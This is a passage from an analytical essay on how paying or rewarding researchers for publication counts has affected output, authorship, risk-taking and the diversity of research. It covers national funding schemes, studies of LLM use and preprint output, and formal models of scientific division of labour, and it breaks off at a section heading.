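The government came close to accepting Butler's view. In 1999 a ministerial discussion paper said that the formula had probably increased the volume of publications "at the expense of quality", and proposed removing publications from it. The universities' vice-chancellors objected, and the government kept the count. Smaller universities had the most to lose, and one earned over 40% of its money from the largest scheme through publications. In arguing for change, Central Queensland University complained that collecting and checking its publication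 data cost more than the publications earned.

### Counts that favour better journals

In 1989 Spain began trying to reward papers without encouraging weak ones, by giving researchers salary bonuses for publishing in prestigious journals, roughly the top third of each field. According to Butler, Spanish output rose well above its long-term trend. The rise is good evidence that researchers respond to such rewards, but not that the response is harmful, since the Spanish government wanted output to rise.

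Norway's designers knew about the Australian case when they linked funding to publications in the following decade, and Schneider's *Publications or Citations* (2015) explains how they tried to avoid repeating it. They put journals and book publishers on two levels and gave more points for a paper in the higher one, which was for leading outlets that together produce about a fifth of a field's publications. They also divided a paper's points among its contributors. Two researchers who add each other's names to their papers gain nothing, because each has twice as many papers but gets half the points for each one.

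Norway's international output rose considerably, while its citation impact barely improved. Schneider and colleagues compared Norway with Australia and concluded that Norway's model had worked better. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) objects that this conclusion contradicts the evidence in their own article. At least in Norway, paying for papers seems to have produced more of them without an obvious fall in impact, but it isn't clear how much the model's two levels contributed to this.

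Britain's periodic assessments allow a slightly different test because they give researchers a deadline. If researchers hurry to finish papers for it, output should rise and fall with the assessment cycle. A critic of one such study, writing in Times Higher Education, accepted that Britain's share of world output fluctuated with the cycle, but only in journals with a low impact factor. The critic found no sign in other reports of large shifts in total output, and pointed out that the study's main data covered only the articles that universities chose to submit. Those data could therefore change because universities selected different papers, even if researchers wrote the same ones.

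### Longer author lists and shorter papers

Researchers can also raise their paper counts without doing more research by sharing authorship and splitting results into smaller papers. Fire and Guestrin looked for signs of both in Microsoft's database. Among papers with at least five references, the average number of authors rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014. In a second database, the average length of a paper fell from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014. Researchers who started their careers in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who started in 2000.

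Longer author lists can account for a lot of this. If a group of researchers writes the same number of papers but lists an average of 4.51 authors on each instead of 1.41, the average researcher's count more than triples. Younger researchers were also less likely than earlier generations to be the first author, who in many fields is the person who did most of the work.

Self-citation rose too. In 1950, 3.67% of papers cited earlier work by one of their own authors, and by 2014, 8.29% did. One paper from 2013 contained more than 250 such references.

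Fire and Guestrin take these trends as evidence that paper and citation counts have become targets. The trends fit this explanation, but we would expect most of them even if it were false. Some experiments need more people, and the paper on the detection of gravitational waves had over a thousand authors. Self-citation would rise even among researchers who never thought about their h-index, because reference lists have grown and people who publish more have more of their own work to cite. Fire and Guestrin also had no comparison group of researchers whose jobs did not depend on counts, so they couldn't separate the effect of targets from the effects of everything else that changed in science over a century.

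Surveys provide more direct evidence. *Performance-based incentives, research evaluation systems and the trickle-down of bad science* (Baccini, 2018) cites one in which 30% of respondents in economics and slightly over 40% in medicine said their papers had included honorary authors, people named without having earned it. The survey drew over 12,000 responses from eighteen disciplines, but its organisers had contacted more than 110,000 scholars, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Most respondents disapproved of such practices, though many felt pressure to take part.

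In 2011, Italy introduced thresholds for papers and citations that researchers had to meet to qualify as professors or to sit on the committees that choose them. Baccini, an economist and a critic of these assessments, gives examples of senior professors whose paper and citation counts jumped after the rule came in. He picked these cases, so they don't show how common the jump was. A more telling account comes from a member of Italy's own evaluation agency, who described a head of department writing to colleagues to make sure that inactive researchers became co-authors. The same official had seen a table of young researchers' forthcoming papers with an extra author assigned to each.

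### Cash for papers in China

Chinese universities went further and paid researchers directly. Quan and colleagues (2017) collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities and found payments from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper in an internationally indexed journal. The largest rewards were for journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, so this was a weighted count like Norway's, but individual researchers had far more to gain.

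According to Baccini, Chinese researchers sent more and more papers to top journals such as *Science* without success. Some researchers also cheated. Between 2012 and 2016, China contributed well over half of the papers that journals worldwide retracted for compromised peer review. In April 2017 the journal *Tumor Biology* retracted 107 papers at once because of reviews faked with invented e-mail addresses. A Chinese government investigation found 486 authors guilty of varying degrees of misconduct.

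China published far less than half of the world's papers in those years, so its size can't explain its share of the retractions. But cash was only one pressure on Chinese researchers, who also needed papers for promotion. Journals also retract few papers, about 1.6 per thousand in 2010, and only when somebody notices a problem. The episode shows that some people will fake reviews when a publication is worth enough to them, but we can't infer from it how the rewards affected ordinary Chinese papers.

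In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash for individual papers and to rely less on counts of indexed papers in hiring and promotion. The retractions up to 2017 came too early to show whether this worked. Anyone comparing Chinese papers from before and after the change also has to account for the Covid-19 pandemic, which began to disrupt research in the same months.

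### When papers become cheaper to write

Researchers who are rewarded for each paper gain more if each one takes less time. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft and polish text, so their arrival in late 2022 is a natural test of how researchers respond. In 2025, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* that researchers posted more preprints, which are papers put online before peer review, after they started using LLMs. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026), the study analysed 2.1 million preprints and found increases of 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background.

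Kusumegi's team could not observe when someone started using an LLM, so they ran each abstract through a program that looks for word patterns typical of LLMs and treated the month of a researcher's first flagged abstract as the month of adoption. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this rule can make output appear to rise when it has not.

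Suppose the program flags each paper with probability p, regardless of who or what wrote it. In a month with n papers, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.2, the chance of at least one flagged paper is 20% in a month with one paper and 67% in a month with five. The supposed month of adoption therefore tends to be busy. Kusumegi's team left that month out of their main graph, but they used the month before it as the baseline. This causes a subtler problem, because the baseline month by definition contains no flagged papers.

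If an author publishes an average of one paper a month, with random variation (following a Poisson distribution), and the program flags 20% of papers, the month before the first flag averages 0.8 papers because it can only contain unflagged ones. The month of the first flag averages 1.9. Later months can contain both kinds, so the average returns to 1. Compared with the baseline of 0.8, the author's output seems to have risen permanently by 25%, although the underlying rate hasn't changed. In general, the false rise is 1/(1 − p) − 1, and it depends only on p, the share of papers the program flags.

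Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors over 30 months, with no effect of LLMs, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they dated adoption by the first flag, the standard test detected a rise in 99.8% of runs. When they assigned the dates at random, the test detected a rise in 4.9% of runs, about what chance would produce.

They then rebuilt the original analysis from public data on preprints and ran it again with three placebos. One flagged papers at random. Another flagged any abstract containing an ordinary word, either "data", "paper" or "find". The third used the LLM detector on papers from 2020 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed. These are the average estimates for the months after "adoption", with the logarithmic coefficients converted to percentages:

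| How they dated "adoption" | Coefficient | Apparent rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| LLM detector | 0.36 | 43% |
| Ordinary words | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random flags | 0.30 | 35% |
| LLM detector, before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

Using the word "data" in an abstract for the first time did not make an author 45% more productive. So the original graph alone is not good evidence that LLMs raise output. Renault and colleagues added that LLMs might still do so.

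Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accepted that the false rise exists but argued that it is too small to explain their result. They also argued that if LLM users did start posting more papers, the placebos would pick up part of that real effect, because random flags would tend to land on those users during their most productive months. In their data, LLM users were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among authors with placebo flags as chance would predict.

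Since the false rise depends on the flagging rate, they compared the detector with random flags at the same rate. At their looser threshold, where the detector flags 14.7% of papers, its estimate exceeded the random one by about 13%. At a stricter threshold, with 5.4% flagged, the excess was about 20%. They also tried several designs that avoid the distorted baseline:

- They identified LLM users from their 2023 papers, then compared those authors' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. It had risen by 17.3% at the looser threshold and 25.1% at the stricter one. The same comparison before ChatGPT found no rise. However, a general increase in preprints between 2022 and 2024 would also show up here.
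- They matched newly flagged authors with others who had posted equally many papers that month but had no flags so far. The flagged authors' output rose by about 7% more. Some of the comparison group adopted LLMs later, which would make this an underestimate.
- They dropped adoption dates altogether and found that authors with more LLM-like text in one quarter posted more papers in the next.
- They flagged the same small share of papers each month, choosing either the most or the least LLM-like. With 0.2% flagged, the estimates differed by 15.3%.

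This is a fairly convincing answer to the narrow criticism. LLM users do seem to have posted more papers, but these estimates, mostly between 7% and 25%, are well below the largest increases in the original study. Kusumegi and colleagues now say they are claiming only that LLM use is associated with more papers, not exactly how many more. They don't claim that LLMs caused the increase. A researcher with three finished experiments to write up has more reason than usual to try an LLM, and would have posted more papers that year even without one.

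The evidence on quality is thinner. Castellacci and colleagues also report from the 2025 study that complex writing used to go with better papers, but that the relationship reversed among papers written with LLMs. If so, a reviewer who takes sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work will now often be wrong. They also cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. LLMs are known to invent references, so they are the likely cause of this tenfold increase. But a paper with a fabricated reference can still report a sound experiment, and auditors can check references far more easily than they can repeat experiments.

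## Why a field needs several lines of research at once

Rewarding researchers for papers can also change what they work on. If one method yields papers faster than another, researchers who need papers have a reason to prefer it, and the field could publish more about fewer questions. Whether this would do harm depends on what a field gains from keeping several lines of research going, including some that most of its members think are unlikely to succeed.

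### Counting topics

Research diversity is how many topics or approaches a field pursues, how evenly it spreads its effort over them, and how different they are. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, calls these variety, balance and disparity, and argues that none is enough alone. Twenty species of beetle have more variety than a dozen species of insects, reptiles and mammals, but are less diverse. A country that gets 90% of its electricity from one of three very different sources may have a less diverse supply than one that relies equally on three more similar sources.

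Shannon entropy combines variety and balance in one number:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the field's effort that goes to topic i. The value of H is hard to interpret, but e^H has a simple meaning. According to van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, it is the effective number of types, meaning how many equally common types would be just as diverse. If a field divides its effort equally among four topics, H is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the effective number is 4. If the shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, then

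H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94

and the effective number is about 2.6. So if a field goes from 25 papers a year on each of four topics to 280 on one and 40 on each of the others, its output has quadrupled and every topic has grown, but its effective number of topics has fallen from 4 to 2.6.

Entropy ignores disparity. Stirling includes it by taking each pair of topics, multiplying their shares by the distance d between them, and adding up the results:

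D = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

On Stirling's measure, two equally popular topics at a distance of 1 score 0.25, while four equally popular topics all 0.2 apart score only 0.075. Entropy would rank the four topics as twice as diverse as the two. Someone has to decide how far apart topics are, and Stirling accepts that people will disagree about the distances.

Distances between pairs of topics can also fail to capture differences in a field's diversity. Suppose a field has three topics, each of which uses three techniques, and any two topics share one technique. The shared technique could be the same for every pair, making seven techniques in all, or different for each pair, making six. The distances are identical in both cases, but the field with seven techniques seems more diverse. Van Dam's proposed measure gives it an effective number of 2.08, compared with 1.89 for the field with six.

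### Ten scientists and one molecule

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favours the phlogiston theory of burning by 51 to 49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that tips it to 51 to 49 the other way. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all change sides as soon as they hear the news. Each chemist is being reasonable, but Kitcher thinks such a community is badly run, because it should have people working on both theories when the evidence is so close.

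In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher is willing to call du Toit's choice irrational for an individual, but he still thinks geology was better off for it.

One could object that du Toit didn't need to believe in drift to work on it. A geologist could believe the better-supported theory and pursue the other without being irrational. Kitcher replies that someone who only wants true beliefs should also pursue the better-supported theory, since working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead to more false beliefs. Pursuing the weaker theory makes sense only for someone who considers what everyone else is doing.

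Kitcher's main example is a race to find the structure of an important molecule, either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. Suppose there are ten scientists. If n of them use X-rays, that method succeeds with probability 0.7n/(n + 1), and if m build models, that method succeeds with probability 0.4m/(m + 1). The two chances are independent, and each extra person on a method helps less than the one before.

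X-rays are the better method for any given number of people, so scientists who choose the better method without regard to each other all use X-rays. They succeed with probability 0.7 × 10/11, or about 0.64. If three of them build models instead, the X-ray team's chance falls only to 0.61 and the model-builders have a chance of 0.30. At least one team succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − 0.6125)(1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.73

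which is the best that ten people can do.

Ambition can lead scientists to divide themselves this way. Suppose a success earns one unit of credit, split equally among everyone using the successful method. A scientist on a team of n using X-rays then expects 0.7/(n + 1) units, and one on a team of m building models expects 0.4/(m + 1).

| On X-rays | On models | Chance of success | Expected credit, X-rays | Expected credit, models |
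|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.064 | – |
| 8 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.078 | 0.133 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.088 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.100 | 0.080 |

When all ten scientists use X-rays, anyone who switches to building models more than triples their expected credit, from 0.064 to 0.2. When seven use X-rays and three build models, nobody gains by switching. An X-ray scientist who switched would expect 0.080 instead of 0.088, and a model-builder who switched would expect 0.078 instead of 0.100.

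Now suppose the university pays by the paper, and each researcher can write three papers a year from X-ray work but one from model-building, whether or not anyone finds the structure. Crowding reduces each person's share of the credit for a discovery, but not the number of X-ray papers each can write. All ten therefore choose X-rays, and the chance of success falls back to 0.64. If model-building yielded more papers, all ten would build models and the chance would be 0.36.

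Scientists who care about both credit and pay would abandon model-building one at a time, the first once the extra X-ray papers are worth more than 0.022 units of credit, the next at 0.063 and the last at 0.136. This could overstate the danger, because journal editors like novelty and might reject X-ray papers if there were too many. But if they didn't, even a small bonus for papers would start to narrow the field.

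Competing for credit can also fail to divide people between methods. Some methods are nearly useless until enough people work on them, and for these Kitcher uses a chance of success of p(3x² − 2x³), where p is the method's best possible chance and x is the share of the necessary workforce that it has. Suppose both methods need four people. With all ten on X-rays, each person expects 0.7/10 = 0.07. One person building models alone would expect 0.0625, so nobody switches. If two people switched together, each would expect 0.10 and the community's chance of success would rise from 0.70 to 0.76. Kitcher concludes that science can benefit if the head of a laboratory has enough power to take the graduate students along to a new method.

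### Being first

The scientists who finish first usually get most of the credit. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that this priority rule suits problems where a second success adds little, even though it looks unfair to a team that finishes a week late. The rule makes scientists favour the programmes most likely to succeed first, but still gives some of them a reason to try the others.

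In the molecule example, suppose that when both methods succeed, each is equally likely to be first and the winners take all the credit. The split of seven and three is still stable. With a hundred scientists instead of ten, 64 work on X-rays if credit is shared for any success, and 69 do under the priority rule, so the priority rule favours the stronger method, as Strevens expects. The best number is 65, but the chance of success is 81% under both rules, so the choice between them hardly matters here.

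The priority rule may also encourage teams to use the same approach. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) finds that rivals competing for a winner-takes-all prize choose projects that are too similar. Suppose two teams each have an even chance of success. If they use the same approach and always succeed or fail together, society gets a solution half the time, and each team expects a quarter of the prize. If one of them switches to an independent approach, society gets a solution three-quarters of the time, and each team expects three-eighths of the prize. If the solution and the prize are each worth 1, the switch is worth 0.25 to society but only 0.125 to the team that makes it, because its rival gets the other half. If switching costs 0.2, the team won't switch, even though society would gain overall.

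Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, questions whether a second success adds so little, since another team getting the same result helps to show that the first team was right. Romero cites an attempt to repeat published psychology studies in which only about 39% of the findings replicated, and a company that could reproduce only 11% of 53 landmark cancer studies. The priority rule might therefore spread scientists well over new projects and still leave too few checking old ones.

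The rule is also less harsh than its name suggests, at least in structural biology, which studies the shapes of molecules like the one in Kitcher's example. According to *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, teams that lose a race in this field are less likely to publish in top journals, but their papers receive only 21% fewer citations.

### When scientists share less

In these models, scientists can see which methods are promising. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied communities whose members have to learn this from each other's results, and argued in 2007 and 2010 that such a community can do better if its members communicate less.

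In a simplified example, five research groups each give a new treatment to ten patients. The new treatment cures 60% of patients on average and the old one cures 50%, but the groups don't know that the new one is better. A group drops the new treatment if fewer than half of the patients it has heard about recover.

If the groups share all their results, they have fifty patients between them. There is a 5.7% chance that fewer than 25 recover, in which case all five groups drop the new treatment and nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. If each group looks only at its own ten patients, it has a higher chance of dropping the treatment, 17%. But the chance that all five drop it is only about 1 in 8,000, and as long as one group continues, the others can learn from its results later.

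The drawback is delay, because there is about a 60% chance that at least one group drops the better treatment, and its patients lose out until the groups compare results. Zollman therefore wanted diversity to be temporary. Scientists can also preserve it by starting with strong opinions and giving them up slowly, but Zollman warned against combining stubbornness with poor communication, in a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*: "Both together make the diversity too stable."

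*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) finds that the benefit of less communication is sensitive to the numbers used in the model. The same is true of the treatment example. If each group has a hundred patients instead of ten, the shared results would mislead everyone only a few times in a million. Keeping the groups apart then gains almost nothing, and there is still about an 8% chance that at least one of them drops the better treatment. So less communication helps most when the data are sparse and the options are hard to tell apart. Real scientists may not know whether they are in that situation, so the result is hard to use as advice.

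### Why scientists play safe

Replacing paper counts with a better measure might not make scientists more willing to take on risky projects, as Gross and Bergstrom (2024) show in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*. The scientific community sees what researchers publish but not how hard they worked or how much risk they took, so it can't tell whether a project failed because it was bold or because the researcher was lazy. Rewarding results gives researchers a reason to work hard, but it also punishes bold failures. Paying everyone the same would let researchers take risks safely, but they would have no reward for working.

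In their numerical example, a researcher chooses an effort e and a risk r, both between 0 and 1. The project yields something publishable with probability e(1 − r), and a published result has an average scientific value of r. The expected value of a project is therefore

e × r(1 − r)

which is highest, at 0.25, when effort is 1 and risk is one half. Effort costs the researcher 0.1e². A reward of w gives satisfaction of √w, so researchers would rather have one unit for certain than an even chance of two.

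If the researcher gets the same reward for every publication, the researcher's best choice is r = 0. This makes publication certain if effort is 1, but the result has no scientific value. In the model, such a scheme couldn't last because public funding depends on what scientists discover.

If the reward instead equals the scientific value of the result, measured perfectly, the researcher's expected satisfaction is proportional to (1 − r)√r, which peaks at r = 1/3. The expected value of the project is 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. This is much better than paying per publication, but the researcher still takes less risk than would be best for science, even though nobody is using a proxy. Rewarding outcomes of any kind can therefore discourage risk if effort is hidden and researchers dislike risking their livelihoods.

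A planner who cared only about discoveries could get the full expected value of 0.25 by rewarding major results far more than minor ones. Gross and Bergstrom find that researchers would be worse off under that scheme, because too many would end up with little to show for their work. Scientists would choose more even rewards for themselves, which would lower the expected value to 0.203, about 19% below the best. If the community could see effort and risk directly, it could give everyone who took the right risk a fixed reward of 0.25. This would keep the expected value at its maximum and make researchers happier than any of the other schemes would.

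This may explain why agencies that run special programmes for risky research also ask applicants what they produced with their last grant. Gross and Bergstrom think this apparent contradiction could be a reasonable compromise for funders who can only check results.

*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates laboratories that spread or die out according to the credit they earn. Here also, risk-taking laboratories take over more often as the prize for risky successes grows. But anyone offering such a prize would need to know which successes had been risky, and that can be hard to tell afterwards.

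Gross and Bergstrom proved that researchers in their model take too little risk when effort affects only the chance of publishing. They expect the same when effort also improves the quality of the results, and a second numerical example supports this, but they have no general proof. The researchers in the model are identical and do one project each. Real scientists can combine a risky project with several safe ones, which should make the problem smaller.

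### The case for concentrating

Pursuing several lines of research at once means supporting people who will probably contribute nothing the field wouldn't have had anyway. In the molecule example, with seven scientists on X-rays and three building models, the model-builders fail 70% of the time. Both groups succeed another 18% of the time, so the model-builders' work makes the difference only 12% of the time. Historians may underestimate how often work makes no difference, because they seldom hear about unsuccessful scientists. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that the known cases of simultaneous discovery leave out everyone who worked on the same problem and failed.

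Splitting the group can also make success less likely. If a method needs all ten people to reach its full potential, as one that relies on a large instrument might, Kitcher's formula for such methods gives the team of seven a 0.55 chance of success and the team of three a 0.09 chance. The chance that at least one team succeeds is then 0.59, compared with 0.70 if all ten people use X-rays.

Kuhn thought concentration was useful for another reason. In 1959 he described an "essential tension" between tradition and innovation, and argued that scientists who work within a firm tradition are, as a community, "more productive of tradition-shattering novelties" (quoted by Art & Organism). Scientists who share methods and expectations can tell when a result is wrong, and they keep working on the same problems until they understand them. For example, chemists had to agree closely on how to weigh atoms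 before they would worry that Stas's careful measurements gave chlorine an atomic weight of 35.5 and not a whole number. If they had all used different methods, they might not have noticed the discrepancy.

Kuhn's argument is about how scientists work, not how many theories a field should have, so it doesn't directly contradict Chang's case for keeping several systems going. Kuhn's argument may also apply less well today. *Essential Tensions in Twenty-First-Century Science* (2024) argues that it rests on assumptions that held when individuals worked within isolated disciplines.

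Stirling, who favours diversity in many settings, also says that it is rarely a "free lunch". To diversify on purpose means putting resources into options that look worse, and often giving up economies of scale. He represents the trade-off by adding the performance of the options to their diversity multiplied by a weight, δ. If a share s of scientists uses X-rays and we score the methods at 0.7 and 0.4, the total is

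0.7s + 0.4(1 − s) + δ × s(1 − s)

Someone who sets δ at 0.3 or less should put everyone on X-rays, while someone who sets it at 0.75 should put 70% there. The formula can't determine which of them is right, because δ is how much each of them values diversity.

### Changing the assumptions

In Kitcher's model, scientists know each method's chance of success. He defends this as an idealisation of scientists' rough sense that too many people are using one method. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, drop this assumption. They represent a research topic as a landscape in which each location is an approach and its height is the importance of what scientists would learn there. Scientists can't see the landscape in advance, so they have to explore it. The model also has no race to finish. After one group of chemists made new building blocks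 for DNA, another put them into a strand and a third studied their stability by computer, so the first discovery opened up the topic instead of closing it. Weisberg and Muldoon think most research is like this.

In one set of simulations, "followers", who are drawn to approaches that others have tried, do worse than scientists who ignore each other. "Mavericks", who avoid those approaches, do far better than either, and adding them to a group of followers makes the followers more productive. The mavericks' advantage would presumably shrink if unfamiliar approaches took more time or resources to try. The simulated landscapes were deliberately simple, and more complicated landscapes often have more minor peaks where a scientist could get stuck.

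It is less certain that ambition would produce enough mavericks. Heesen's *The credit incentive to be a maverick* models scientists who must trade off a project's impact, chance of success and speed. In the model, those who maximise their credit do not form particularly effective communities. Kitcher's result that credit-seekers divide their work well therefore depends on what choices they have, and it would be risky to assume that real rewards lead scientists to divide their work well.

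The value of temporary diversity is better supported, because it appears in models with very different mechanisms. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* finds that stubborn individuals, noisy communication and sparse social networks all help a group by maintaining this diversity, which keeps the group from settling on one solution too early. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the same mechanisms can do harm if they delay agreement on a theory that works.

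The exact division of labour matters less than whether anyone is working on the alternative. In the original molecule example, moving one scientist in either direction from the seven-three split lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point, but moving the last model-builder to X-rays lowers it by almost seven points. If model-building is only useful with several people, however, keeping one person on it achieves little, and the community has to keep a whole team there.

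## Whether rewards for output narrow the range of research

People who say that science is narrowing may be making any of three claims:

- Rewards for output steer individual researchers towards safe topics.
- When a field publishes a very large number of papers, old work becomes entrenched and new ideas struggle to get attention.
- AI tools concentrate researchers on the same questions.

Only the claim about safe topics directly concerns rewards. A field produces more papers when more people work in it, and researchers may converge on AI tools because the tools work. So even good evidence that a field has narrowed doesn't show that counting papers narrowed it.

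### Safe and risky projects in biomedicine

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, looked at how often biomedical scientists try something new. They took about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database, and drew a link between any two chemicals that the library had listed for the same article. They then sorted the links in each year's articles from 1983 to 2008 into five strategies:

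- Jump: at least one of the chemicals is new to the database.
- New consolidation: nobody has linked these two known chemicals before, and they belong to the same cluster of closely related chemicals.
- New bridge: nobody has linked the two before, and they belong to different clusters.
- Repeat consolidation: the link is already known and lies within one cluster.
- Repeat bridge: the link is already known and connects two clusters.

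Repeats made up 85.8% of all links. New links between known chemicals made up 12.4%, and jumps only 1.8%.

These shares hardly changed over the period, although opportunities for new work grew. For each link scientists had already made, there were 22 untried ones in 1983 and 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists were increasingly focusing on established knowledge.

This is weaker evidence of narrowing than it looks, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of chemicals. Ten times as many chemicals give about a hundred times as many pairs. Foster and colleagues argue that scientists are missing opportunities even if most untried pairs are worthless. That may be true, but the share of links that were new stayed at about one in seven throughout the period, so scientists became more conservative only relative to what they could have tried.

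The evidence on rewards is more useful. Papers that used rarer strategies received more citations, about 2.26 more on average for a strategy ten times less common, and the number of citations also varied more. For whole projects, the averages were 8.38 citations for papers with only repeat links, 11.00 for papers with a new link but no new chemical, and 12.90 for papers with a new chemical. But scientists only get these citations if the project leads to a paper. Someone who wants as many citations as possible, and doesn't mind risk, should choose the project with the highest value of

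chance of success × average citations if it succeeds

A project with a new link is then worth choosing only if its chance of success is at least 8.38/11.00, or 76%, of a repeat project's chance. For a jump, the threshold is 8.38/12.90, or 65%. Foster and colleagues think risky projects probably succeed less often than this, which would make repeating known links the best way to collect citations. They couldn't check this because failed projects leave no abstracts in MEDLINE.

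Paper counts should discourage risk even more than citation counts do. If every paper counts as one, a risky project is worth choosing only if it succeeds at least as often as a safe one. Suppose a repeat project succeeds 80% of the time and a jump succeeds 60% of the time. The jump has more expected citations (7.7 compared with 6.7) but fewer expected papers (0.6 compared with 0.8), so a scientist would choose it if their job depended on citations but not if it depended on papers.

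Some scientists take risks anyway. Foster and colleagues found that winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry made new links and jumps more often than other scientists, as did scientists who wrote the most-cited papers. The researchers think the hope of extraordinary success is the most plausible reason scientists take as much risk as they do. But prizewinners may also have better laboratories or safer jobs, which would make failure less damaging. The comparison also leaves out scientists who took equal risks and won nothing.

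### What researchers do with more security

Foster and colleagues observed scientists' choices, but not how those choices change when the rewards do. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined this by comparing two ways of funding life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its investigators great freedom to experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has shorter review cycles, expects scientists to deliver what they promised, and is less forgiving of failure when deciding whether to renew grants.

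Because HHMI chooses very successful people, Azoulay and colleagues compared its investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similar achievements, and tracked how both groups' work changed over time. The HHMI investigators went on to produce high-impact papers at a much higher rate. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of inquiry.

This is fairly good evidence that the terms of funding affect what scientists study. It is less clear which terms mattered, because HHMI investigators got more time, more freedom and more tolerance of failure all at once. HHMI may also be good at spotting people who are about to do something important, and matching scientists on their past achievements wouldn't remove that advantage. Neither funder paid scientists per paper, but papers are an obvious way to show progress when a grant comes up for renewal.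 The comparison is therefore relevant to paper counts only as one part of the pressure for quick results.

Tenure, a permanent university post, allows a similar comparison within one person's career. Academics on the tenure track have several years to earn it, and their publication rates typically rise sharply during that time and peak just before they succeed. Afterwards, output typically stays high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry but falls substantially in fields such as mathematics and sociology. Academics also do more novel and risky research after tenure, though they write fewer highly cited papers. Comparisons between people who got tenure at different ages, and with researchers in settings that don't have it, link these changes to tenure rather than to getting older.

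So the timing is about what we would expect if pressure to publish discouraged risky work. But a tenure committee usually looks at more than the number of papers, and all of its demands end at the same time. The comparison also can't show how the pressure affected people who failed to get tenure and left.

HHMI investigators produced more high-impact papers, while newly tenured academics produced fewer. This may be because HHMI still rewards success in the long run, whereas tenured professors keep their jobs whether or not they succeed. That would fit Gross and Bergstrom's model, in which secure pay lets researchers take risks but also removes their reward for working hard. If so, relaxing the pressure to publish would broaden research but wouldn't necessarily lead to more discoveries.

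### When a field publishes more than anyone can read

Rewards could also affect the range of research indirectly, by increasing the number of papers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that researchers in a field can publish so many papers that new ideas no longer get proper attention.

First, readers and reviewers who can't keep up with the literature understand each new paper by relating it to well-known ones. Authors therefore present their work as an extension of famous papers and avoid ideas that are hard to present this way. New papers then disproportionately cite the papers that already have the most citations.

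The second mechanism is competition between new ideas. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. When grains fall slowly, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when they fall quickly, many small avalanches interfere with each other and none spreads far. Similarly, a promising paper may need time to become known through one reader after another, and a crowd of rival papers can interrupt this.

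Chu and Evans tested these ideas on 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. Electrical and electronic engineering shows the pattern well. As the field grew, its most-cited papers took a larger share of all its citations:

| Papers per year | Share of the top 0.1% | Share of the top 1% | Share of the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
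| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The order of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the top 50 papers in each field and calculated the correlation between each year's ranking and the next year's, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. The predicted correlation is 0.25 for a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, the most-cited papers received on average as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% received about 17% fewer and those further down received about a quarter fewer.

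New papers rarely reached the top of a large field, and those that did got there quickly. Among papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1%, the predicted median time to get there was nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but under a year in one with 100,000. This fits the idea that good papers in large fields no longer gain recognition gradually. Papers in large fields were also less likely to be disruptive, as measured by whether later authors stopped citing the older work a paper built on.

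Part of the rise in the rank correlation could occur because chance affects rankings less in larger fields. If a paper averages 10 citations a year, random variation will typically move its total by about 3, or a third, compared with about 32, or 3%, for a paper that averages 1,000. The top 50 papers in a small field have fewer citations each, so their order would change more from year to year even if readers' interests were just as stable. The citation shares in the table don't depend on the exact order of 50 papers, so they are better evidence of entrenchment.

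### Separating size from age

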